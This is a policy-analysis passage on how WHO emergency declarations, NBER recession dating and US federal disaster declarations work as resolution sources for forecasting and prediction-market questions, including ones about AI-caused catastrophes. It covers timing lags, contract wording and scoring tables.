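In remarks that WHO (2026) published on May 20, Tedros said this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee. The Independent Panel, in *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026), took his decision as a sign of how grave the situation was. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that the committee's "prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the outbreak was an emergency. A committee is a weaker check when it meets after a public declaration, because disagreeing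 would mean asking the Director-General to reverse himself.

Tedros also ruled in the original declaration that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. The first temporary recommendations followed on May 22 and varied by country, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) shows. The DRC and Uganda, for example, were to trace contacts and screen departing travellers, while countries far from the outbreak were mainly to prepare for imported cases.

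In August, the committee called the epidemic's continuing growth in the DRC a matter of grave concern, although Uganda had found no new cases since July 16. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Tedros again determined that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Kenya and Nigeria later reported cases as well. By November 17, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros extended the emergency the next day, and Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) put the toll at more than 5,900 deaths by November 24.

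The outbreak had the same official status in November as in May, when the DRC had reported 80 suspected deaths. A question that resolves on the declaration alone therefore shows very little about how bad an outbreak became.

### How forecasters did

Questions about PHEICs have been easy to resolve. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the World Health Organization declare a new Public Health Emergency* (2021) covered August 2021 to July 2022. Its one-sentence resolution rule made the answer depend on an official declaration by WHO. The question resolved Yes on July 23, 2022, the day Tedros declared the mpox emergency and eight days before the window closed. The crowd's last forecast put the probability at 30%.

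Metaculus' *Will WHO declare the spread of monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* (2022) resolved on the same day. Its 143 forecasters gave a declaration a 60% chance, but their question allowed until the end of the year. Two sites could report very different probabilities for questions that the same decision resolved, partly because one question allowed five more months.

A second Metaculus question, *Will the WHO declare a new so-called Public health emergency* (2024), covered the period from February 2024 to August 2025. It resolved on August 14, 2024, when Tedros declared the second mpox emergency within hours of the committee's first meeting. Forecasters had put the chance at 47.7%. This is close to what the historical record alone would have suggested. WHO had declared seven emergencies in the 16.6 years since the regulations took effect, or about 0.42 a year. If declarations arrive at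 random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 19 months is:

1 − e^(−0.42 × 1.58) ≈ 49%

Here 1.58 is the length of the window in years. Even a short list of past designations can give forecasters a sensible starting point.

Forecasters did worse when they had to predict how soon the Director-General would act. In May 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on whether WHO would declare Ebola a PHEIC by June 30. On the evening of May 16, hours before the declaration, a Yes share cost 14 cents, according to Orrery's *Ebola emergency by June 30?* (2026), a page that tracks the contract. An undated snapshot in Polymarket's *Ebola emergency by June 30?* shows a price of 22 cents.

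Traders may have been relying on precedent. All eight earlier declarations had followed a committee meeting, Tedros had not yet called one, and the last Ebola emergency in the same region had taken 350 days to declare. But the contract had attracted only about $4,400 in trades, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices was 5 cents, so the price is weak evidence of what informed forecasters believed. After the declaration, Polymarket Explorer showed Yes shares trading at up to 99.9 cents.

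The contract's wording avoided two possible disputes. It accepted a declaration about "Ebola", "Ebola virus disease" or an Ebola outbreak. A contract that named only "Ebola virus disease" could have been disputed, because WHO called this illness "Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus" and reserves "Ebola virus disease" for a different virus. The contract also excluded designations by other bodies. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, also declares continental emergencies, and it declared one over mpox in 2024, a day before WHO did.

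### Why "pandemic" is a harder word to resolve

WHO has no established procedure for declaring a pandemic, although many people would rather bet on a pandemic than on a PHEIC. It declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on January 30, 2020. Tedros first said that the disease could be "characterized as a pandemic" at a press briefing on March 11, and newspapers around the world reported this as a declaration. The regulations at the time had no pandemic category, so the word had no legal effect. In 2009, WHO announced the H1N1 pandemic by moving to the top level of its six-level influenza alert scale, 47 days after declaring the H1N1 emergency. It has since abandoned that scale.

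Polymarket Explorer's *New pandemic in 2026?* reproduces a contract that resolves Yes if WHO "declares any disease a pandemic" by the end of 2026. The rules do not define what counts as declaring. If WHO's Director-General declared a pandemic emergency because a disease was at high risk of spreading widely, traders could disagree about whether WHO had declared a pandemic or only warned of one.

Polymarket's contract on an Ebola pandemic, which Accrue's *Ebola pandemic in 2026?* reproduces, is more carefully worded. It requires WHO to "explicitly" characterise Ebola as a pandemic, and a PHEIC alone is not enough. But any official WHO report, publication or press briefing that clearly does so will count. The outcome therefore depends on everything WHO's staff publish or tell the press over several months, rather than on one formal decision, and an imprecise phrase in a minor document could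 start a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro's study of Polymarket contracts found that those on whether someone will use a particular word are already among the most disputed on the platform.

Solflare's *Pandemic in 2026?* lists a contract that resolves Yes if any disease "becomes a pandemic", with the outcome "verified from WHO". The question is whether a pandemic occurs, but the rules do not specify what WHO has to publish to verify one. The contract bans trading by WHO employees and by anyone with non-public information, which is sensible because governments tell WHO a lot in confidence.

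The prices also suggest that traders did not treat "pandemic" as a strict designation. On May 16, Orrery's *Ebola pandemic in 2026?* (2026) showed an 8% chance that WHO would call Ebola a pandemic that year, more than half the 14% chance of a PHEIC by the end of June. WHO had never called an Ebola outbreak a pandemic, even the one in West Africa that killed more than 11,000 people. The pandemic contract ran six months longer, and low prices in small markets are often unreliable, but some traders may have been betting on the chance that a loose reading of "pandemic" would resolve the contract as yes.

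The contract on WHO declaring any pandemic attracted many traders despite its unclear wording. It had drawn about $1 million in trades by the time of the snapshot in Polymarket's *New pandemic in 2026?*, compared with $26,000 for the Ebola PHEIC contract. This does not show that traders prefer vague rules, because the pandemic contract also ran for a full year and covered every disease. But far more money depends on the word "pandemic", which WHO has never had to define for this purpose.

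The new tier gives question writers a better option. They could ask whether the Director-General will determine, under Article 12, that an event is a pandemic emergency. WHO already answers this directly in its statements on Ebola, including when the answer is no.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank faced a similar choice when it designed insurance against pandemics, and it based payouts on counts of cases and deaths rather than WHO declarations. In 2017, it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps. Investors received high interest, but if a large enough outbreak occurred, some or all of their money would go to poor countries. The Bank hoped to avoid a repeat of 2014, when aid for West Africa's Ebola outbreak arrived slowly.

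It wanted payment conditions that investors could model and check. A modeller can simulate thousands of outbreaks and estimate how many would kill 250 people, but cannot estimate in the same way how willing a future Director-General would be to declare an emergency. Using a PHEIC as the condition would also have let one official trigger payments of hundreds of millions of dollars, and it would have given governments that stood to receive the money a reason to lobby for a declaration.

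For a coronavirus, the riskier class of bonds required at least 250 deaths and the safer class 2,500. At least 20 of the deaths had to be in a second country. The outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks, and cases in poorer countries had to be growing fast enough. The figures came from WHO's reports, so the Bank still relied on WHO to collect and publish the data.

COVID-19 met the conditions in mid-April 2020, about 11 weeks after WHO had declared a PHEIC. By then it had killed more than 100,000 people. Most of the delay came from the 12-week rule in the Bank's conditions, and would have happened even if nobody had disputed the facts. The facility paid out $195.84 million, which the Bank divided among 64 of the world's poorest countries.

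The conditions worked even less well for Ebola in Kivu and Ituri. That outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful died outside the DRC, so it never reached the 20 deaths required in a second country. The bonds paid nothing, even though WHO eventually declared a PHEIC. The Bank did send money from a separate cash fund. It did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

Replacing the Director-General's judgment with numerical thresholds made the outcome easier to verify, but the Bank still used its judgment to set those thresholds. An official can adapt to an outbreak that nobody foresaw, whereas a bond or a forecasting question has to use the conditions its authors chose beforehand.

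### How the PHEIC scores on the eight checks

These scores apply to using a PHEIC to resolve a question about a catastrophe. If the question were only whether WHO will declare an emergency, a PHEIC would clearly pass the first check.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal meaning | Poor | Covers the risk that disease will spread, with no minimum harm and no finding of cause |
| Need for a request | Good | The Director-General can act without one, but depends on governments for information |
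| Who decides | Poor | One official, who can overrule the committee or act before it meets |
| Time taken | Mixed | From 2 to 350 days, with no deadline for a decision |
| Revision or appeal | Good | No appeal, and ending an emergency does not cancel the original declaration |
| Publication | Good | A dated statement on WHO's website |
| Survival of the body | Fairly good | 196 states are bound by the regulations, but the US has left WHO and withdrawn its funding |
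| Incentives | Mixed | A declaration attracts help, but can also provoke travel bans |

Tedros' second term ends in August 2027, so any question with a later deadline depends on a successor who may have a different attitude to committees and early declarations. The incentives to report and declare outbreaks could also change. WHO advised in May 2026 that no country should close its borders, but the United States barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda. If affected governments come to expect such bans, they will have more reason to resist a declaration or to report outbreaks late. Criticism for being slow creates pressure in the opposite direction. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that WHO had been "a little late" to identify the 2026 outbreak, and Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it.

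The weakest point of a PHEIC as a resolution source is its legal meaning, which may not match what a question asks. Of the nine emergencies, only H1N1 influenza, Ebola in West Africa and COVID-19 had clearly passed 10,000 reported deaths by late November 2026. If a PHEIC were used to resolve a question about an outbreak that kills at least that many people, the other six would have been false designations, even though WHO had applied its own definition correctly. Requiring both a PHEIC and 10,000 deaths in WHO's published figures would remove most of those errors. If the question were about an outbreak that an AI system had helped someone create, a different body would still have to establish where the pathogen came from.

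## NBER recession dates: a trusted ruling that comes late

The NBER committee that dates US recessions has always taken at least four months to announce that one has started, and it once took a year. WHO, by contrast, declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after Uganda reported a confirmed case. Economists and journalists use the committee's dates even though no law gives it any authority. A question writer who relies on the committee gets a ruling that few people dispute, but it may come long after the question was supposed to close.

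### What the committee decides

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) set up its Business Cycle Dating Committee in 1978. NBER's president consults the chairs of the committee and of NBER's board, then appoints specialists in macroeconomics and business cycles as members. Robert Hall chaired the committee for 46 years, until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024.

The committee identifies peaks and troughs. A peak is the month when economic activity is highest before a significant decline, and a trough is the month when it is lowest before a sustained rise. A recession lasts from the peak to the trough, so it can end while activity is still depressed. One recession officially ended in June 2009, but payroll employment didn't pass its earlier high until May 2014.

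NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A downturn must meet each of the three criteria (depth, diffusion and duration) to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the 2020 downturn as a recession even though it lasted only two months, because the fall was so deep and widespread.

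Members mainly consult six monthly measures: personal income excluding government transfers, payroll employment, employment in the household survey, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. The dollar figures are adjusted for inflation. The committee has no fixed rule for weighting the measures and can consider others. For example, it normally gives little attention to unemployment insurance claims, but it used them in 2020 because the official employment survey for March covered the period around the 12th, just before millions of people lost their jobs.

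The committee also dates peak and trough quarters separately from peak and trough months, using gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people and firms earn. The quarterly and monthly dates can disagree. The most recent peak month was February 2020, but the peak quarter was the fourth quarter of 2019, so a question about whether the economy would peak in 2019 would have had two official answers. Question writers also have to distinguish the peak from the start of the recession, because NBER counts the month after the peak as the recession's first month.

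### Why people accept a private committee's dates

NBER published its first business cycle dates in 1929, and the research of its economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns became the standard work on the subject. In 1961 the US Department of Commerce began printing NBER's dates in a monthly publication. NBER says the department did this without endorsing them, but Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, conclude that the publication treated them as essentially official. The US government publishes no chronology of its own, so anyone who rejects NBER's dates has to find or build another set.

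The committee has also protected its reputation by waiting. It announces a peak or trough only after members have no doubt that it occurred and the statistical agencies have made their routine revisions. It has never changed an announced date, although NBER says it would correct one that proved wrong. Anyone can check its reasoning, because the data are public and the committee publishes a statement with each turning point.

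The committee also has little at stake. Treasury may have to pay insurers after it certifies a terrorist attack, and a WHO declaration can provoke travel bans. NBER doesn't owe anyone money when it dates a recession. Its members mainly risk their professional reputations by getting a date wrong, so they have very little reason to rush.

### Every announcement since 1980

The table gives the committee's complete record. The lag is the number of calendar months between the turning point and the announcement.

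| Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
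| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

On average, the committee has announced peaks 7.3 months after they occurred (range 4 to 12) and troughs 15.2 months after (range 8 to 21). In 1991 and 2020, the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun. In 2001, the announcement came in the recession's final month.

The committee takes longer to identify troughs because it has to decide whether a recovery is real or only a pause, and the indicators may conflict. By July 2003, GDP was 4.0% above its 2001 low, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee gave more weight to GDP as the broadest measure. It placed the trough in November 2001 and ruled that any new downturn would be a separate recession. In the early 1980s, two downturns came so close together that the committee had to decide whether they were one recession. It counted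 two, partly because the main indicators had recovered strongly in between.

The committee can act faster when a decline is steep and widespread. In June 1980 it announced a peak before the official figures had shown any fall in total output, because the monthly measures were dropping almost everywhere. The recession that followed the December 2007 peak was among the worst since the 1930s, but the decline was gradual at first, so the committee took longer to announce that peak than any other.

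NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* also lists seven memos that the committee issued between 1979 and 2010, separately from its 12 rulings. A question should count only the announcement of a peak or trough, because traders could otherwise argue over whether a memo expressing concern about the economy amounts to a declaration. The committee has no regular procedure for announcing that a recession has not happened, so a question should resolve No if the committee has not announced one by a set deadline.

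### How the criteria have shifted

The committee's dates have been stable since 1978, but the test NBER uses to set dates has changed. Christina and David Romer, who traced the changes, were both members of the committee at the time but wrote in a personal capacity.

Before 1929, NBER's researchers relied on written accounts of business conditions and on a few indexes, most of which measured activity relative to its long-term trend. In a growing economy, measuring against the trend tends to place peaks too early and troughs too late, which makes recessions look longer. After the Second World War, researchers used a changing list of indicators that included unemployment, wholesale prices and output in current dollars. In 1972, the economist Solomon Fabricant pointed out that inflation can push up output in current dollars while the economy is shrinking. A review in 1975 changed four earlier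 dates, moving three peaks by one month and one trough by three months.

The modern committee stopped using unemployment and now considers only broad measures of real activity. Those measures have kept changing too. Two of the six that NBER lists today, consumer spending and the household survey of employment, were not among the main measures that Romer and Romer named in 2019.

Romer and Romer recommend a larger change: defining a recession by a rise in economic slack (idle workers and unused productive capacity) instead of a fall in activity. They argue that the present definition doesn't separate changes in an economy's normal growth from departures from it. Activity seldom falls when normal growth is fast unless something has gone wrong, but if normal growth is slow, a minor disturbance can push activity down without leaving many people idle. They would also give statistical methods a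 larger role in choosing dates, without eliminating judgment.

NBER has not adopted the proposal, and the possibility that it will hardly matters for a question that closes in a year or two. By the 2040s, however, the committee might apply a different test under the same name, and it would not issue a second ruling under the old test. The writer of a question about that decade can accept whatever definition is in force at the time or use a numerical criterion instead.

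### Two falling quarters of GDP

The usual numerical rule is two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP, which newspapers often call the definition of a recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the figures, publishes its first, or "advance", estimate about a month after each quarter ends. The rule is therefore quick to apply, and it requires no judgment.

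NBER gives several reasons for rejecting the two-quarter rule. The committee considers more than GDP, and it gives gross domestic income equal weight in its quarterly dating. It also needs monthly dates, while the rule uses quarterly data. Finally, it requires a significant decline, whereas two quarters of tiny declines in GDP would satisfy the rule. Even so, the committee's decisions usually match the rule.

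In 2001 the committee found a recession, but GDP did not fall for two quarters in a row, so anyone who had bet on a recession under the GDP rule would have lost. The figures the committee cited in 2003 imply that GDP had dropped only about 0.7% from its high to its low.

In 2020 the committee's ruling and the GDP rule both indicated a recession, but the ruling came first. The committee announced the February peak on June 8, and BEA did not publish its advance estimate for the second quarter until July 30. The GDP rule was also met only because the collapse straddled two quarters. A two-month collapse that began in April and was over by June might have reduced GDP in only one quarter. That is a serious weakness in a question about a sudden shock, such as an AI failure that stops payments for several weeks.

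The first half of 2022 produced the opposite error. In July of that year, BEA estimated that GDP had fallen at annual rates of 1.6% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the second. Employers were still adding jobs, and the committee never announced a peak. In September 2024, BEA revised the second-quarter fall to a small rise. A contract that settled on the July 2022 estimates would have paid out on a recession that appears in neither the committee's chronology nor the revised GDP data.

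### Germany's disputed recession

Revised figures moved Germany in the other direction. In May 2023, statisticians lowered their earlier estimates to show GDP falling by 0.5% at the end of 2022 and 0.3% at the start of 2023, which met the two-quarter rule (Fortune, 2023).

Econbrowser's *Recession in Germany?*, a May 2026 blog post, notes that Kalshi had no active market on a German recession because it had already marked the outcome as "determined". The market's rules required two quarters of falling GDP. *WRECSS*, Kalshi's general terms for recession contracts on other countries, uses the same test with International Monetary Fund data and ignores revisions made after a contract expires.

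The organisations that date business cycles had not found a recession in Germany. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, models its method on NBER's. The most recent turning point in its *Business Cycles of the German Economy* is the end of the coronavirus recession. Two American organisations that date cycles in several countries, the Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI) and the Conference Board, had not declared a new recession either. Econbrowser attributes this to employment, which rose until the end of 2024 while GDP was falling. The weakness had not spread across the economy as an NBER-style definition requires.

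Other experts did call it a recession. The research institutes that prepare forecasts for the German government wrote in *Joint Economic Forecast for the German Economy #2-2025* (Projektgruppe Gemeinschaftsdiagnose, 2025) that the country had been in recession for two years. *ifo Economic Forecast Autumn 2025* (Wollmershäuser, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) dated its start to the jump in energy prices in 2022. A year later, in *Aufschwung mit Strukturproblemen* (Projektgruppe Gemeinschaftsdiagnose, 2026), the institutes more mildly described several years of cyclical weakness, followed by an upswing from the end of 2025.

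Kalshi's result was therefore a reasonable use of the word, but a question tied to the German Council of Economic Experts would have had a different answer. In *Moderate Economic Momentum* (2025), the council still called the contraction of 2023 and 2024 a phase of weakness, even though revised data from July 2025 showed it was much sharper than earlier figures had indicated.

By 2026 the pattern had reversed, with employment and hours worked falling while GDP rose strongly. Econbrowser's *The Recession Chronologies of Germany* (2026) argues that it would be hard to call this a recession. The post compares dates from ECRI, the German Council and the economist Laurent Ferrara, who used an algorithm to find peaks in GDP and industrial production. Someone writing a question about a German recession has to choose between such chronologies instead of simply naming NBER, as they could for a US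 question.

Germany also illustrates Romer and Romer's concern about slow growth. The institutes expect GDP to grow by only 0.4% in 2028, and they blame an ageing population for the economy's declining capacity to grow. When normal growth is that close to zero, two slightly negative quarters are not strong evidence of a slump.

### Three contracts on a US recession

Traders could bet on a US recession in 2026 through at least three contracts. Robinhood's *Recession this year?* gives the rule for Kalshi's contract. *Forecasters Price Recession Risk at 38% By Year-End* (Torres, 2026) describes the contract on ForecastEx, an exchange affiliated with Interactive Brokers. ClearMarket's *Will the US be in a recession by the end of 2026?* reproduces Polymarket's contract.

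| | Kalshi | ForecastEx | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves Yes if | GDP falls for two consecutive quarters | GDP falls for two consecutive quarters | GDP falls for two consecutive quarters, or NBER announces a recession |
| Period covered | 2025 or 2026 | To the end of 2026 | Second quarter of 2025 to fourth quarter of 2026 for GDP; 2025 or 2026 for NBER |
| GDP estimate used | Latest available, including advance estimates | Final | Latest available, including advance estimates |
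| Role of NBER | None | None | Enough on its own, if the announcement comes in time |

Kalshi's contract is the easiest to misread. Kalshi's *NBERRECSS*, which sets out the terms, names BEA as the only source and mentions NBER only in that code. A trader who saw the code might reasonably assume that the committee's ruling mattered. The title "Recession this year?" is misleading too, because two falling quarters in 2025 would also have resolved the 2026 contract Yes. According to Kalshi's *Recession this year?*, the previous edition likewise ran to the end of 2025 but covered 2024 as well.

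Kalshi once used an even looser definition. Its contract "Will there be a recession?" paid out if GDP fell in any one of four quarters, according to Kalshi's *Rule 40.2 New Contract Submission* (2021). The exchange has sold contracts on two different events under the name "recession", and neither is the one the committee dates.

The choice of GDP estimate can also change the result. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that BEA's second estimate of annualized GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was 0.9 percentage points higher than its first, or advance, estimate. A revision of that size would turn a reported fall of 0.5% into a rise of 0.4%. Kalshi and Polymarket could then have paid Yes on the advance estimate, while ForecastEx, which waits for the final one, paid No.

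The contracts also treat missing data differently. If BEA fails to publish the last advance estimate, Kalshi's contract expires a week after the scheduled date. Kalshi can also name a new source if the old one becomes unreliable. Polymarket's rule sets no fallback date. NBER's committee has until BEA publishes to rule, so a delay at BEA would give it more time.

Polymarket's wording appears to contain a drafting error. If, at the end of 2026, the latest estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is negative, the market stays unresolved until the figure for the fourth quarter of 2026 is published, and resolves Yes if that is negative too. Those quarters are more than a year apart. Polymarket almost certainly meant the third quarter of 2026, but a literal reading would allow a Yes without two consecutive falls.

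Traders seem to have paid little attention to the difference between the rules. Polymarket's contract should usually cost more than Kalshi's because it offers a second way to win. In April 2025, Econbrowser's *“Recession” Odds* found nearly equal prices for that year's versions and raised the question of whether bettors understood the distinction. After the Iran war began in 2026, Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026* reported recession odds of 31.6% on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket.

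A rough calculation suggests a larger gap. Of the six recessions since 1980, only the one in 2001 lacked two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. If a sixth of future recessions are like that, and the committee announces about half of those in time, the NBER route raises the chance of a yes resolution by roughly a twelfth. At a price near 30%, that is 2 or 3 percentage points. Fees and thin trading could hide a difference that small, so the prices don't prove that anyone misread the rules.

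### Could the committee rule before Polymarket's deadline?

Polymarket requires NBER to announce a recession by the time BEA publishes its advance estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026, due around the end of January 2027. If the economy peaked in May 2026, the committee would have eight months to announce it. It has announced four of its six peaks within eight months, with lags of 4, 5, 6 and 8 months.

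| Peak month | First month of recession | Months available | Past peaks announced that quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | February 2026 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| February to April 2026 | March to May 2026 | 9 to 11 | 5 of 6 |
| May 2026 | June 2026 | 8 | 4 of 6 |
| June or July 2026 | July or August 2026 | 6 or 7 | 3 of 6 |
| August 2026 | September 2026 | 5 | 2 of 6 |
| September 2026 | October 2026 | 4 | 1 of 6 |
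| October or November 2026 | November or December 2026 | 2 or 3 | 0 of 6 |

If the committee matched its record speed of 2020, a recession would have to start by October 2026 to resolve the contract Yes by this route. At the committee's average speed for announcing peaks, the recession would have to start by June 2026.

These figures give an estimate of t, the chance that a designation comes in time. If a recession were equally likely to begin in any month of 2026, averaging over the 12 months and the six past lags would give a t of about 56%. Moving the deadline to the end of 2027 would raise t to 100%, based on the same six lags, though six cases are too few to rule out a longer delay.

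A recession that began late in 2026 would not meet the GDP rule in time either. Econbrowser puts GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.2%, so a fall in the fourth quarter would be the first of the two that the rule requires. The second could come only in 2027, after the period the contracts cover. If the US economy entered a recession in November 2026, all three contracts would very probably resolve No.

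Polymarket's phrase "has occurred" creates one more risk. Most readers would accept the announcement of a peak, but a trader could argue that a recession has not occurred until it has ended. The committee would then have to announce a trough. Its fastest such announcement took eight months, so the recession would need to end by May 2026.

### How a recession date scores on the eight checks

These scores are for a question about whether the US enters a recession.

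| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal meaning | Good | No statute defines the term, but the committee's definition is widely accepted |
| Need for a request | Good | The committee acts on its own initiative |
| Who decides | Fairly good | A group of specialists, who apply no fixed formula and can wait as long as they like |
| Time taken | Poor | 4 to 12 months for a peak and 8 to 21 for a trough, with no deadline |
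| Revision or appeal | Good | No appeal, and no changes to any date announced since 1978 |
| Publication | Good | A dated list on NBER's website, though silence can mean either "no" or "not yet" |
| Survival of the body | Good | NBER dates from 1920 and needs no renewal by Congress, but the committee depends on federal statistics |
| Incentives | Good | Members gain little from either answer and have reputations to protect |

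For an AI catastrophe, the first score would drop to poor because the committee does not rule on what caused a recession. A disaster could also kill thousands of people without reducing national output enough for the committee to declare a recession.

The committee appears accurate partly because most economists treat a US recession as whatever the committee dates. Its coverage is therefore close to 100% and its false designations close to zero almost by convention, and there is no independent list of recessions to check those figures against. A body that ruled on AI disasters would not have this advantage at first, because people would form their own view of what had happened from the deaths and damage, and would judge the body by whether it agreed.

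## Federal major-disaster declarations: a decision about aid, not about severity

President George W. Bush declared a major disaster in New York on the day of the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Pueblo of Acoma, a Native American tribe, waited 251 days after its request before President Donald Trump declared one over storms and floods in September 2025. A declaration is official, easy to recognise and often much faster than an NBER ruling. But it also commits federal money to the recovery, so the president is deciding whether a state or tribe should get aid, which is only loosely related to how bad the disaster was.

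### From damage assessment to decision

The procedure comes from the Stafford Act of 1988. Local officials first estimate the damage, and the state or tribe can then ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to inspect it with them. If the damage looks serious enough, the governor or tribal leader asks the president for a declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2019), a governor must activate the state's emergency plan, show that the disaster is more than state and local governments can handle, and agree to share the costs. After an obvious catastrophe, the governor can request a declaration before the damage assessment is complete.

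The president cannot declare a major disaster without a request, and California did not make one after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting.

FEMA then divides the damage to roads, buildings and other public infrastructure by the state's population, and generally recommends a declaration if the result passes a set threshold. That threshold is now $1.94 per resident, according to the Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of Trump that has tracked his disaster decisions up to late October 2026. A state of 40 million people would need about $78 million of damage and a state of 600,000 only about $1.2 million, so the same accident could meet the threshold in Wyoming but not in California. In 2013, tornadoes devastated rural towns in Illinois, but the damage fell below the threshold for a state with so many people.

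Deaths do not count towards the figure, and damage to businesses generally doesn't either. A gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, but almost all the physical damage was to the club. The Congressional Research Service suggests that FEMA could assign a dollar value to each death. At $9.1 million per death, the value the Department of Transportation used for safety decisions, the Pulse deaths would have come to $446 million, compared with the roughly $30 million of damage Florida needed to meet the threshold. Under the present method, an AI failure that killed thousands of people without damaging public property would add nothing to the figure.

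FEMA can recommend a declaration on other grounds when damage is below the figure. The president can ignore FEMA's recommendation, whether for or against, and may declare a major disaster, declare a more limited "emergency" instead, or refuse. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has noted that the statute defines a major disaster by reference to the president's own determination. Even an enormous catastrophe is therefore not legally a major disaster until the president decides that it is.

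A governor can appeal a refusal, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Management and Assistance* defines an appeal as a request for reconsideration, so it is not a hearing before an independent body. Appeals sometimes succeed. On August 3, 2026, Trump refused New Hampshire's request for a declaration over flooding. The governor appealed on August 18, and Trump approved the request on October 7. The Pueblo of Acoma also won on appeal. A question that resolved No at the first refusal would have resolved incorrectly in both cases.

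Courts are unlikely to review a president's decision on whether to declare a major disaster. The Stafford Act shields the government from claims over how officials use, or fail to use, their discretion. The D.C. Circuit (2019) treated this provision as a bar on judicial review, and the district court in *California-Nevada Methodist Homes, Inc. v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2001) quoted an earlier ruling to the same effect. Both cases concerned aid to particular recipients, so neither settled whether a governor could challenge the refusal of a declaration. But the provision probably covers refusals too, because the statute leaves the decision to the president's discretion.

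### Which disasters fit the definition

Under the U.S. Code, a major disaster can be any natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane, earthquake or drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". Either kind must occur in the United States, and the president must find the damage severe enough to warrant federal aid.

The definition of a major disaster used to be wider. Jimmy Carter used an older law to declare emergencies over toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida in 1980. Many in Congress felt presidents were stretching a law meant for natural disasters. In 1988 Congress removed the words "or other catastrophe" from the definition, which left a short list of human-caused events that qualify.

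The table shows how presidents have treated ten disasters that were not storms, earthquakes or other traditional natural hazards. Most of the examples of refusals come from the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

| Event | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled off Alaska | Emergency request refused |
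| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Destruction of a federal building | Emergency the same day, major disaster a week later |
| TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Explosion in flight, 230 deaths | Major disaster request refused |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Destruction of the World Trade Center | Major disaster in New York the same day |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 22 illnesses | No declaration |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | Two bombs, followed by a manhunt | Emergency after two days |
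| Flint, Michigan, 2016 | Lead in the city's drinking water | Emergency declared, major disaster refused |
| Pulse nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 deaths | Emergency request refused |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic | Nationwide emergency, then major disasters in all 50 states |
| East Palestine, Ohio, 2023 | Derailment and fire on a train carrying hazardous chemicals | Major disaster request refused |

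Only three of the ten led to a major disaster declaration. Because these are prominent cases and not a random sample, they cannot reliably show what share of disasters receive one. They do show that a deadly, famous and plainly extraordinary disaster can go without a declaration.

Flint, Michigan, is the clearest case of a request refused because it didn't meet the definition of a major disaster. In January 2016, Governor Rick Snyder asked President Barack Obama to declare a major disaster because lead had contaminated the city's water. FEMA replied that the contamination was not a natural disaster and that no fire, flood or explosion had caused it. Snyder appealed, arguing that corrosive water had "flooded" the city's pipes over a long period and that lead entering water is a natural process. The appeal failed, although Obama declared an emergency.

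The response to COVID-19 showed that the part of the definition covering natural catastrophes is more flexible. The statute's list of natural catastrophes does not mention disease, but it is only a list of examples. Trump became the first president to approve a major disaster declaration for an infectious disease, and he eventually approved one for every state, the District of Columbia, five territories and three tribal nations.

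An event can also fit the definition and not receive a declaration. Bill Clinton refused a state request after TWA Flight 800 exploded, and Joe Biden refused one after the train in East Palestine caught fire. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 began with an explosion and released more than 200 million gallons of oil, but the government managed the response under its separate rules for oil spills and called the disaster a "Spill of National Significance". A forecasting question that named only the Stafford Act would not have covered that designation.

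### Would an AI disaster qualify?

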